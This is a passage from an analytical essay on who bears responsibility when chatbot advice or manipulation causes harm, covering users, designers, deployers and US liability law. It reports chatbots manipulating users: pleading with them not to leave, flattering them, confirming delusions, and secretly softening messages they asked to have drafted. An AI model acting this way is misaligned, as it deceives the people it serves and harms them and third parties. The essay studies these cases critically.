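| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 37.4 |

The hint of one more thing was by far the most effective tactic. People rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to want the company sued, stop using the app or warn others about it. That may be reasonable, since the hint kept people for about a minute and a half on average, and replying "what is it?" does little harm. Even so, De Freitas and colleagues found that people who got the hint stayed out of curiosity, not because they expected to enjoy the conversation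 more.

Premise 1 fails here regardless of premise 2, because a user who says goodbye has stopped seeking influence. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of the users replied politely, and one offered to come back after 8 p.m. Someone reading a log of such a conversation could easily mistake it for willing participation, because the user stayed and kept typing.

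Whether these replies are manipulative also depends on the definition. A plea not to leave is open pressure. It might also be trickery if it makes users feel guilty about abandoning a program that can't be lonely, although guilt didn't explain why people stayed. On the hidden-influence view, the plea manipulates a user who takes it as affection, but not one who recognizes it as an attempt to keep them there and leaves. Klenk's definition applies if the apps produce these replies because the replies keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues think this is the case, since the companies earn more when people stay longer. But the audit can't show how the replies came about, and some of the apps offer characters written by users, who may have made them clingy.

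### Manipulation that passes for help

People can hardly seek a tactic they don't recognise. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 and showed each one 11 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair used a manipulative tactic, and the other answered the same question without it. The interviewers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative, without telling participants about this difference.

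Nearly all participants noticed product plugs and sexual role-play, but only half noticed excessive flattery. Many mistook flattery for good manners and a long-winded answer for thoroughness. In one example, participants compared two replies to a user who had stopped taking medication. One reply praised the user's courage, and the other was more careful. One participant found the praise "heart-warming" but felt deceived after reading the more careful reply.

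The study's overall recognition rate is unclear. Shi and colleagues report that people recognised the tactic in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that the average person recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics (68%). The higher figure may include people who saw the tactic only after the interviewer explained it. Both figures probably exceed what people would notice in ordinary use, where they aren't asked whether a reply is manipulative or shown a neutral version for comparison.

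In 57 of the 310 cases, people preferred the manipulative reply even after recognising the manipulation. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The company's argument applies best to these users, because they know what the chatbot is doing and want it anyway. It applies much less well to the participant with the medication example, who welcomed the praise because they thought it was sincere.

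### Control and knowledge

If the chatbot did manipulate the user, premise 3 no longer applies to them, but they may be responsible in some other way. Someone whose friend guilt-trips them into lying has still told a lie. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be fully autonomous while being manipulated, and that anyone who claims a loss of autonomy therefore has to show evidence of it. Philosophers have written a great deal about whether total brainwashing removes responsibility, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few have asked whether everyday manipulation reduces it. It seems reasonable to treat everyday manipulation as a partial excuse that depends on how far it weakened the person's control or knowledge.

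A person has control here if they could recognise a good reason to stop and would respond to it, so being physically able to stop is not enough. A furious user still had control if they would have put the phone down on hearing that their partner had been at a hospital all evening. Control comes in degrees, and anger, exhaustion and fifty encouraging replies from a chatbot can all reduce it.

The person with the difficult partner knew more about the message than about the chatbot. They knew what the message said and could guess how it would feel to read it, which is the knowledge that matters most to responsibility for hurting someone. They probably knew that chatbots make mistakes, but may not have known that chatbots lean towards agreement, or that their verdicts on an absent person are worth little. They also couldn't easily tell how reliable the chatbot was, a difficulty that Heersmink,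 de Rooij and colleagues discuss in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. In March 2023, one of the researchers asked ChatGPT when the Mona Lisa was painted, and it answered 1802, about three centuries too late. Current models rarely fail on such questions, which may make their reliability harder to judge, because a user who has seen a hundred correct facts has less reason to expect a bad verdict.

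Premise 4 is therefore at least partly true of most adults who send a message. They know enough to be responsible for what they sent, but they have some excuse for what they believed.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Sometimes a person lacks control or knowledge at the crucial moment through their own fault. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame the driver for choosing to drink before driving. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame tracing. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have avoided getting drunk.

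Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the trouble when they made the earlier choice. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas argues that people often could not have foreseen it. In one of his examples, a boy deliberately becomes a jerk at school to be popular, and as an adult he lays off his employees with needless cruelty. The boy could not have foreseen that he would one day treat employees this way.

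Chatbot users are often in the boy's position. Someone who starts asking a chatbot about quarrels can't easily foresee that a year later they will send its drafts without reading them. Each small step may be sensible when they take it, especially if the last thirty answers were good. But users can foresee more as they gain experience. A person who has already regretted two late-night messages knows what happens when they consult the chatbot while angry. If they do it again, the blame for the third message can trace back to that choice, and they deserve less sympathy than they did for the first.

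### Responsibility for a belief

The person may say they sent the message because they sincerely believed their partner was manipulative. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the philosopher W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is safe and knows he should pay to have it inspected. He talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages the ship has survived, and watches it leave without worry. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance.

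Clifford holds that the shipowner is guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to that belief. He had reached it by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford adds that the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since he would still have formed his belief in the wrong way.

People can't simply decide to believe something, such as that their partner is honest, and this is a natural objection to holding users responsible for their beliefs. But people do choose whom to ask, how to put the question and when to stop asking. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, draw on a philosophical tradition in which people are answerable for their beliefs even without direct control over them. They describe belief offloading as a process in which someone adopts a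 belief because of a chatbot's output, acts on it and goes on relying on it. On their account, this can happen even if the person feels that they reached the belief on their own.

Whether a chatbot user resembles the shipowner depends on how they handled their doubts. Someone who gets a balanced answer, rewords the question to leave out that they shouted, and keeps asking until the chatbot agrees has done much the same as he did, though the chatbot makes it quicker. Someone who tells the story as fairly as they can, asks once and gets a bad verdict has not acted like him, because they looked for evidence and it misled them.

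Clifford's standard, that nobody should ever believe anything on insufficient evidence, is too strict for everyday life. The philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that friendship often depends on trusting people before there is enough evidence. But his argument doesn't excuse the user here, because it supports giving a partner the benefit of the doubt rather than deciding they are guilty because a chatbot said so.

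### When failing to check is negligent

Nobody can check everything, so failing to check is negligent only when a reasonably careful person would have checked. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. It compares the burden of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by its size. Adapted to checking a chatbot's answer, a person ought to check when:

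B < p × q × L

Here B is the burden of checking, p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that a check would catch the error, and L is the loss if nobody catches it.

Suppose that an accountant asks a chatbot for a client's tax deadline. A check takes ten minutes and costs £20. If the chatbot is wrong once in 50 times, a check catches nine errors in ten, and a missed deadline costs £5,000, then checking saves 0.02 × 0.9 × £5,000, or £90, on average. The accountant ought to check. If the same chatbot is equally likely to be wrong about a recipe, and the loss is a £15 dinner, a ten-minute check saves 27 pence, and skipping it is sensible. (All of these numbers are invented.)

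The person sending the message can't look up the right answer, so most kinds of checking are unlikely to catch a mistake. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" is nearly useless if it changes its answer to match what the user seems to want. Waiting until morning or asking the partner what happened takes almost no effort and might catch many mistakes. Doing neither looks careless, even though failing to fact-check the chatbot's verdict doesn't.

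The test has limits. Users don't know p, and a confident chatbot makes it seem smaller than it is, so the fair standard is the estimate a careful person in their position would have made. Less checking is also required as chatbots improve, though the amount never reaches zero when the possible loss is large enough. Finally, the test adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. The shipowner, for example, saved money by skipping an inspection that would have protected the emigrants.

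### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The company's argument depends heavily on who bears the loss. An adult who puts their savings into a single stock on a chatbot's advice, knowing the advice may be wrong, has accepted the risk for themselves. They may have been foolish, but they have wronged nobody else. If they later complain to the company, their request for advice counts against them. It counts less if the chatbot flattered them into following the advice, because accepting the risk of an honest mistake is different from accepting flattery.

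When the influence harms someone else, the user's request can't serve as that person's consent. A user's partner, for example, never agreed to let a chatbot judge them. Asking for the influence may weaken the user's complaint against the company, but it can't weaken the partner's complaint against the user or the company. It may even strengthen the partner's complaint against the user, if the user was looking for something to use against them.

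### Four cases

The user who sent the regretted message is responsible for hurting their partner, because they had control, knew the words would hurt, and could have waited. The chatbot's agreement partly excuses their belief that the partner was manipulative. It excuses sending the message much less, because even a manipulative partner might not deserve a cruel message. The user can fairly say "It wasn't me" about the style, but that doesn't remove their responsibility unless they were so distressed that they could no longer have stopped.

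The argument fails for a user in psychosis. Suppose someone comes to believe that the neighbours are spying on them, asks a chatbot about it every night, gets confirmation and smashes the neighbours' camera. This person participates more than almost anyone, if participation is measured by requests. But they may be unable to respond to evidence against the belief or see that they are unwell, so they may lack both the control and the knowledge that responsibility requires. Their responsibility can rarely be traced to an earlier choice, because few people could foresee a psychotic episode when they first opened the app. Someone who has recovered, and knows that such conversations made an earlier episode worse, has a reason to make plans while well, though a relapse may take away the ability to follow them. Awareness of being unwell can also fade gradually, so a person early in an episode may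 keep some responsibility. Even suspecting the chatbot of sycophancy may not be enough to protect a user, as it wasn't for Eugene Torres.

The same caution applies to other users in crisis. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which had falsely told him that his wife and children were dead. The paper calls this an almost textbook example of AI manipulation. His widow believes he would still be alive without the conversations, though nobody can test this. He had sought out the chatbot's company, but it would be a serious mistake to blame him for what it did to him.

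A 15-year-old falls between these cases, and how responsible they are depends on the act. Suppose a companion app suggests posting a classmate's secret, and the teenager does it. Most 15-year-olds know that this is cruel and could refrain, so they bear real responsibility, though less than an adult would. Now suppose the same teenager stays up until 2 a.m. because the app's character keeps pleading with them not to go. They have harmed mainly themselves and have had little chance to learn how such apps make money. Many adults in the farewell experiment answered such pleas politely, so it would be odd to demand more resistance from a child. A teenager's request for influence also shouldn't count as consent in the way an adult's might, for the same reasons that societies limit what teenagers can sign.

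The professional has the weakest excuse. If the accountant passes on the wrong deadline unchecked and the client pays a £5,000 penalty, it hardly matters whether the chatbot was confident, or even manipulative. The client was paying for someone to know the deadline or look it up. The client also took no part in the conversation and may not have known about it. An accountant who never learned that chatbots make mistakes is to blame for that too, because keeping up with one's tools is part of the job, so tracing the blame back to that earlier failure works well here. The accountant is less to blame if a careful check would have missed the error. Some of the blame shifts to the firm if it set a workload that left no time for checking.

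### Less credit for good results than blame for bad ones

The accountant would have earned little praise for passing on a correct deadline. A group of philosophers, lawyers and scientists has argued that this imbalance between credit and blame is typical of generative AI. In their view, according to the University of Oxford's *Tackling the ethical dilemma of responsibility in Large Language Models*, users can't take full credit for good text that a chatbot produces, but can be responsible for harmful uses and careless checking. Two of the group, Sven Nyholm and John Danaher, describe an "achievement gap", in which useful work gets done but people get less recognition and satisfaction from it.

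This can seem unfair to the user. If having the chatbot write nine-tenths of a good report reduces the user's credit, it seems that having it write nine-tenths of a bad one should reduce the user's blame by as much.

The best answer is that credit depends on skill and effort, while blame depends on whether someone failed in a duty they could have met. The user supplied little skill or effort, but the accountant could have checked the deadline however little of the work they did. The same imbalance also arises without AI. A driver who gets home without hitting anyone earns no praise, but one who runs a red light and injures a cyclist deserves blame.

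If that is right, the imbalance applies to users who contribute little, and not necessarily to everyone who uses a chatbot. A researcher who asks an original question, spots the flaw in the chatbot's first answer and reworks the result has used skill and deserves credit. A user who passes on an error despite checking as carefully as anyone could expect deserves little or no blame. Some credit also doesn't depend on skill. If the person with the difficult partner has a chatbot draft an apology and means every word of it, they deserve credit for deciding to apologise, though not much for the wording.

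## What designers and deployers are responsible for

The company whose chatbot wrote the apology, or the cruel message before it, could say that it never chose the words. Nobody there read the draft before the user sent it, and nobody could have predicted it, because the chatbot composed it from what the user had just typed. If responsibility requires control and knowledge, the company seems to have had neither.

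### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias turns this excuse into a general argument. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave, so whoever operates it has control and takes responsibility. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks machines that keep learning in use break this arrangement. In one of his examples, an elevator in an office tower adjusts itself to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap. Society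 could avoid such gaps by giving up learning machines, but he considers that unrealistic.

Matthias's argument fits chatbots less well than elevators. His machines keep learning while in use, often where their makers can't observe them. A chatbot's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same until the designer trains a new version. During a conversation, only the text that the model processes changes. That text includes any stored memories, and companies decide how memory works. Companies can also study the many conversations that run on their computers, as Anthropic did.

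Nobody can predict a particular answer, but companies can estimate how often a bad one will occur. Matthias seems too quick to dismiss such statistics on the grounds that knowing 97% of elevators run well doesn't guarantee that any one of them will. A restaurant that knows one in 6,000 of its oysters will make someone ill is responsible for serving them without a warning, even if it can't say who will get ill. One in 6,000 was also Anthropic's rate for severe potential to distort a user's actions. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. This concession covers many complaints about chatbots, since they are often about how a company trained or sold its product.

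In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that a different gap arises when chatbots talk. If a friend says the bank is open on Sundays, the friend owes the listener a good reason for saying so, and an apology or excuse if it turns out to be closed. Users expect much the same of a chatbot, but a chatbot doesn't seem able to owe anyone anything. Some philosophers answer that the company speaks through the chatbot. Löhr accepts this for purchases: if a customer orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon owes the customer the chocolate. He also thinks a company is responsible for racist output, and for a product that keeps making mistakes long after it should have learned. But if a future Alexa wrongly reports that the sun is shining, he thinks it would make no sense to resent Amazon.

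Löhr may be right that nobody at the company vouched for the sentence "your partner is manipulative", which leaves open who owes the user an apology for it. The company can still be to blame for releasing a product that gives such verdicts confidently. Löhr's examples involve an assistant still learning its owner's habits, so its early mistakes are partly excusable. But a chatbot won't learn to stop misjudging someone's partner, because it rarely finds out what the partner was really doing.

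### Novels, video games and chatbots

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) answer the company's excuse by comparing chatbots with older media. The title refers to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. After it was published in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men. By the paper's modest standard, someone is responsible for a harm if a reasonably careful person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk.

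| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shapes the content | The author | The developer, with some choices left to players | The user and the chatbot, within limits the company sets |
| What the maker can change after release | Almost nothing | Rules and features, through updates | The chatbot's behaviour, at any time |
| What the maker can observe | Very little | Mostly patterns across many players | Individual conversations as well as patterns |
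| Natural stopping points | Ends of chapters and of the book | Ends of levels, in many games | None |

Voinea and colleagues argue that a chatbot's maker bears responsibility because it can see how people use the chatbot and change it after release. In their view, this outweighs any reduction in responsibility from having less say over a conversation's content than a novelist has over a novel's. Goethe couldn't watch his readers or rewrite the copies on their shelves. Riot Games, which makes the online game *League of Legends*, tracks abusive behaviour and has automated systems that intervene. A chatbot company can go further and change how the chatbot itself behaves. When the company behind the companion app Replika noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it updated them to reduce erotic role-play.

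Voinea and colleagues write in their paper's abstract that companies are responsible "when chatbot use leads to harm". They conclude more narrowly that responsibility depends on whether a company took reasonable steps against risks it could manage. Their argument supports only the narrower claim. A company that tests carefully, fixes what it finds and still fails to prevent one strange and unforeseeable case has met their standard.

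If companies were responsible only for harm they knew about, they would have a reason not to study their chatbots' conversations. The standard of a careful person avoids this, because a careful company would have studied them. But Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring tools struggle with sarcasm and idiom, and Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they may miss a pattern that builds up over weeks. A company can therefore know that some users will spiral without noticing that a particular user is spiraling now.

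Some designers give up control of their model by publishing its weights, which lets anyone download and run a copy. These designers can't see the resulting conversations or recall the copies, which puts them closer to Goethe than to Riot Games. Their main chance to prevent harm comes before release. Afterwards, the firm that puts the model in an app has most of the control. Voinea and colleagues refer only to "AI companies", which leaves out this division between designers and deployers.

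### Whether chatbots are fictional characters

The comparison with novels assumes that people treat chatbots as fictional characters. Voinea and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who describes fiction as a game of make-believe. A child playing doctor uses a cup as a stethoscope, and a reader similarly uses a novel's text to imagine people who don't exist. Both can have strong feelings without being fooled. One of the paper's examples is a woman called Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo. She said she didn't believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were.

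According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, the philosopher Tom Roberts argues that the idea also explains why people can confide in a chatbot for months yet have few qualms about wiping its memory.

*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) examines several long chatbot conversations that ended badly and finds that most of the users did not experience them as role-play. One was Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe in May 2025 that he and ChatGPT had invented a new branch of mathematics. Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence and compared it to the AI butler in the *Iron Man* films, so fiction clearly influenced how he saw it. But he also took its warnings about internet security seriously and expected government agencies to react. When he had doubts, the chatbot gave him a new story,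 first about self-taught inventors and later about government surveillance. These cases can't show how most people see chatbots, because Roine and colleagues chose them for being alarming and Brooks probably selected which excerpts to share. They do show that make-believe is a poor description of what some of the people who come to harm are doing.

Make-believe also seems a poor description of asking for advice. The person with the difficult partner isn't pretending to have a partner. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, replies that the make-believe concerns only the speaker. Users imagine that somebody is talking to them, and they can learn real facts through that game. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) discusses the distinction from Walton that underlies this reply. A child who climbs on a couch and calls it a fire truck cares about the imaginary truck. Someone who says that a town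 lies on the heel of Italy is using an imaginary boot to describe a real place. If asking a chatbot about a partner is like the second game, the chatbot's verdict is a claim about the real partner, and comparing it to a novel doesn't help much. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, similarly argue that treating chatbots as fiction offers insights but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns.

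Most of the case against the company doesn't depend on treating chatbots as fiction. The company can foresee certain harms and change the product whether users see the chatbot as a character, a reference book or a friend. The fiction claim adds a complaint about design. Voinea and colleagues call chatbots "leaky" fiction, because companies give them features that weaken the boundary with real life. Chatbots remember past conversations, their replies look like a friend's text messages, and they may say that they missed the user yesterday. They also have few conventions like the ones novels and films use to signal that they are fiction, or the safety rules that live role-playing games have against "bleed", in which a character's feelings spill over into the player's life.

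The same complaint applies when the chatbot isn't playing a fictional character. A company that makes its chatbot sound like someone who knows and cares about the user is encouraging more trust than the chatbot deserves, whether the chatbot is giving relationship advice or playing a boyfriend.

### What the designer decides and what the deployer decides

When one firm both trains a model and runs the app, it makes all the choices that matter here. When two firms are involved, they usually divide the choices like this:

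| Choice | Who usually makes it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Designer | Rewarding approval teaches the model to agree |
| Default tone | Designer | The model gives confident verdicts on people it knows little about |
| Memory | Both: the designer trains the model to use stored notes, and the deployer decides what to store | Old complaints colour new answers |
| Persona | Deployer | The character always takes the user's side or pleads with them to stay |
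| Audience and age checks | Deployer | Children use a product meant for adults |
| Engagement targets | Deployer | Staff have a reason to make conversations longer |

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that a flaw in a model reaches every product built on it unless something downstream catches it. So the designer should test for known problems such as sycophancy, fix the ones that only training can fix, and tell deployers about the rest. The deployer's mistakes affect only its own users, but it may have the last chance to catch the designer's. It should test the model with its own persona and audience, which the designer can't do for every app, and report what goes wrong. Gulati and Oliver also want organisations to disclose the commercial aims behind a chatbot. This duty falls mostly on the deployer, which usually chooses those aims.

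Suppose a small firm launches an app with a relationship coach called Robin, using a model it rents from a large AI company. The AI company trained the model partly on users' ratings, and its own tests show that the model tends to side with users in quarrels. The small firm tells Robin to be "always in your corner" and pays staff bonuses when people spend more minutes in the app. The person with the difficult partner asks Robin for a verdict and a message, sends the message and regrets it. (Both firms are invented.)

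If the AI company warned its customers about the tendency and the small firm ignored the warning, the small firm deserves most of the criticism. The AI company still deserves some, especially if it knew that relationship apps were using the model and it could easily have made the model less agreeable.

The judgement changes if the AI company hid its test results. That company is then mainly to blame if the small firm ran sensible tests and told Robin to ask how the partner saw things, but the model drifted back into agreement after fifty messages, as chatbots can when they build on their own earlier answers. But if the user turned out to be 14, the small firm would have to explain its age checks whatever the AI company had done. The AI company could also have made such checks a condition of renting the model.

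### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100%

If both firms were careless, each may try to reduce its own blame by blaming the other. This doesn't work even if we consider only what each firm caused, as the invented numbers in the table show. They give the chance that Robin delivers a one-sided verdict in two versions of the story.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Careful training, neutral persona | 10% | 10% |
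| Agreeable training only | 70% | 20% |
| "In your corner" persona only | 70% | 20% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

In version A, the two firms' mistakes together raised the chance by 70 percentage points, but correcting either one would lower it by only 10. Each firm can truthfully say that its own choice made little difference. In version B, correcting either mistake would lower the chance by 60 points. Those two effects add up to 120 points, which is more than the whole rise, so there is no fixed total for the firms to split.

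The philosopher Michael Zimmerman made the corresponding point about blame in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). He argued that an extra culprit doesn't necessarily leave less responsibility for the others, although people often talk as if each bad outcome came with a fixed amount. Suppose two people, unaware of each other, each put a lethal dose of poison in the same glass. Each can be fully to blame, and finding the second poisoner doesn't make the first any less of a murderer. Zimmerman would say the same if it turned out that both doses were needed to kill the victim. Other philosophers disagree about that case, because each poisoner supplied only part of the cause.

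The small firm therefore can't reduce its blame just by proving that the AI company was at fault. It has to show something about its own situation, such as that the AI company's secrecy left it with no reason to suspect a problem. The firms' blame doesn't reduce that of the user who sent the message, or vice versa.

Compensation, unlike blame, has to be divided, because a loss is a fixed amount. If the user had sent a false accusation to the partner's employer and the partner lost £9,000 in wages, the two firms and the user might all be fully to blame, but the partner should still receive £9,000, not £27,000. An order for each to pay £3,000 would not mean that each was only a third to blame.

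### Many hands and the nearest human

It can be as hard to find the person responsible inside a firm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains, no single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, and separate groups build parts that also depend on other organisations' software. Machine learning adds repeated rounds of training with different settings. The number of contributors grows again when someone uses the product. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists several influences on what an AI agent does, including the system prompt, the user's prompt, the model's own text and any connected tools. It says that no user, developer or deployer has complete control.

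Responsibility doesn't require complete control, though. Probably nobody at OpenAI wanted the GPT-4o update to flatter people, but the company chose to release it despite some testers' doubts. The problem of many hands is a good reason for firms to record who decided what and to give a named person the power to stop a release, but it doesn't excuse a firm. The firm can be responsible for organising the work so badly that no employee could see the whole problem.

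When blame is hard to trace, it often falls on the human operator closest to the technology. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After a blockage stopped the flow of water through part of the system, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room gave no direct reading of a crucial water level. An indirect reading misled the operators, who shut off pumps that would have helped, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters and designers had built a control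 room that gave operators misleading information.

A support worker who has to approve 200 chatbot replies an hour is a much better example of a moral crumple zone than the person who sent the cruel message. That person could read the message and knew the partner better than anyone at the company did. If a reply gives a customer dangerous advice, the support worker's name is on the approval, but the employer set a pace that made careful reading impossible. Ordinary users can end up in the worker's position if a company tells them to check everything and then blames them for errors they had no realistic way to catch.

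### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Who is to blame for a harm and who should prevent the next one are separate questions. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Applied to chatbots, this idea gives the duty to prevent harm to whoever can do so most cheaply, whether or not they did anything wrong.

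Suppose Robin gives a million verdicts a week, and 1,000 of them lead to messages that people regret. The table compares four precautions, using invented figures and valuing users' time at £10 an hour.

| Precaution | Weekly cost | Regretted messages prevented | Cost of preventing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user waits five minutes | £833,000 | 500 | £1,667 |
| The deployer has Robin ask for the partner's side | £10,000 | 200 | £50 |
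| The designer retrains the model (this app's share) | £16,000 | 400 | £40 |
| Users wait five minutes in the riskiest 2% of conversations | £16,700 | 300 | £56 |

Asking everyone to wait is by far the most burdensome precaution, because a million people have to do it every week. It requires almost nothing of the company, which may be why such advice is popular with companies. A company can make one change for all of these users, and it can learn from conversations that no single user will see. The ranking would change with different numbers. The last row also leaves out the burden of finding the riskiest conversations, including a loss of privacy.

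Some mistakes are easiest for the user to prevent. For example, if a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel but leaves out that they shouted, only the user knows about the omission, and mentioning it takes ten seconds. The principle can therefore give duties to several parties at once.

The principle that responsibility belongs to whoever can most easily prevent a harm shouldn't be used to assign it to the victim. If a user follows a chatbot's bad relationship advice and hurts their partner, the partner might have been able to avoid the hurt more easily than anyone else by blocking the user's number, but had no duty to do so. The principle is fairer for choosing among people who take part in an activity or profit from it. It also has to account for the good advice that people would lose. A company could prevent all of its chatbot's bad relationship advice by having it refuse to discuss relationships,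 but many people would be worse off.

Sometimes no affordable precaution makes a chatbot safe enough. Voinea and colleagues argue that if a companion chatbot keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it, the responsible choice may be to restrict it, delay it or take it off the market.

### How well the safeguards work

Voinea and colleagues recommend many safeguards, including reminders that the chatbot is fictional, tools for tracking one's own use, time limits for minors and less memory of personal details, but they give no trial results for the package as a whole. Anthropic recommends user-level safeguards and user education, but hasn't reported testing whether either reduces disempowerment. The best evidence on such measures comes from experiments that had other purposes.

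| Safeguard | Relevant evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Less agreeable models | In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people apologised or admitted fault more often after critical replies than after sycophantic ones | No neutral replies for comparison |
| User-level monitoring | No trial | False alarms and loss of privacy |
| Breaks | Two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness in the trial by Zhao and colleagues | A two-week block is very different from a pause in a chat |
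| User education | Warned users spiralled less often in simulations by Chandra and colleagues | The users weren't real people |

Making models less agreeable is the measure with the strongest support, and it also works for people who never read a warning. It is commercially difficult because users rate agreeable answers higher. Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient", because users also hand over decisions when no flattery is involved. For example, a user can let an honest chatbot choose their words many times a day.

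Monitoring whole histories could catch that pattern, but it will raise many false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 1,000 of an app's million users are in serious trouble, and a monitor detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly. These mistakes do little harm if the app responds by asking users how they are sleeping, but a great deal if it locks their accounts or contacts a relative.

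A break probably helps more if it gives people something to think about than if a timer only delays the message. Students who had to explain their reasoning accepted wrong advice from ChatGPT much less often. The pause in Yang's experiment made people less likely to send a letter, but we can't tell from this whether they made better decisions. Companies can at least stop discouraging breaks and let people say goodbye, as the wellness app Flourish did.

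Education has the weakest record. Labeling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive, and some people preferred replies they knew were manipulative. Specific habits, such as checking with a second chatbot, may be easier to teach than general wariness. Brooks got out of his delusion after describing it to Google's Gemini, which told him he had seen how convincingly a language model can produce a false story. That is one case, and a second chatbot might have agreed with the first.

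### Privacy, paternalism and the freedom to defer

A company can notice that someone has asked about the same partner every night for a month only if it stores those conversations and links them. They contain the secrets of both the user and the partner, who never agreed to this. Deleting old conversations, as Anthropic does, protects privacy but makes slow changes in a user harder to study. A company could keep a running score instead of the text, run the check on the user's own phone, or monitor only people who opt in. Opting in respects choice but will miss many who need monitoring, since someone sure that their chatbot has found a hidden truth is unlikely to ask for supervision. Changing the model is much less intrusive, because a company can measure the model's average behaviour without tracking individual users, and this is another reason to try it first.

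Safeguards can also be paternalistic, restricting people for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may force an adult to do something merely because it would be better for them. Some adults want a chatbot to tell them what to do, perhaps because they are exhausted or have noticed that it chooses better than they do. A chatbot that answers every question with "what matters most to you?" would be no use to them.

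The objection is strong against forced breaks and locked accounts, but much weaker against duties that restrict only the company. For example, if a company removes messages that plead with users to stay, they are still free to stay. The objection also doesn't favour agreeable chatbots, because the designer has to choose some default tone and flattery is no more neutral than frankness. Users who want a blunt decision or a sympathetic listener could ask for one or choose it in the settings.

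Mill's principle doesn't cover children, and it allows interference to prevent harm to others, such as the partner. But a chatbot that refuses to draft an angry message may achieve little, since the user can write a worse one without help. It is better for the chatbot to ask a question first or say openly what it won't write. Secretly softening the message, as some models did in Yang's tests, overrides the user's decision while appearing to follow it.

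Adults can defer to a chatbot if they want to, even about their relationships, but this is a free choice only if they know roughly what they are deferring to. The company owes them an honest account of the chatbot's limits and an easy way to go back to deciding for themselves.

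## How courts and laws divide liability

A company that fails to give users that honest account may never have to pay for the consequences. Anyone seeking compensation has to fit what happened into a legal claim, and most of the available claims are far older than chatbots. OpenAI alone faces many lawsuits over what ChatGPT told people, but courts have answered few of the questions these suits raise.

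### The legal tools

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his blood-thinning medicine. The chatbot says yes, he stops, and he has a stroke. (The case is invented. The rules that follow are American, because most of the lawsuits are.)

He could sue the company for negligence. He would have to show that it owed him a duty of care, that a reasonably careful company would have acted differently, and that its failure caused his stroke. For example, he might argue that a careful company would have tested how its chatbot answers people who want to stop taking a prescribed drug.

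He could also argue that the chatbot is a defective product. This would be a strict liability claim, so he would not have to prove carelessness. Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI sets out the two tests California uses. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. California's Supreme Court made the second test easier for claimants in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

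Another possible claim is failure to warn. A manufacturer has to warn of dangers that it knew about, or could have known about given the science of the time. The man must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference, which could be difficult. If people stop noticing the usual notice that chatbots make mistakes, he can argue that it was never an adequate warning, but the company can reply that he would have ignored a better one too.

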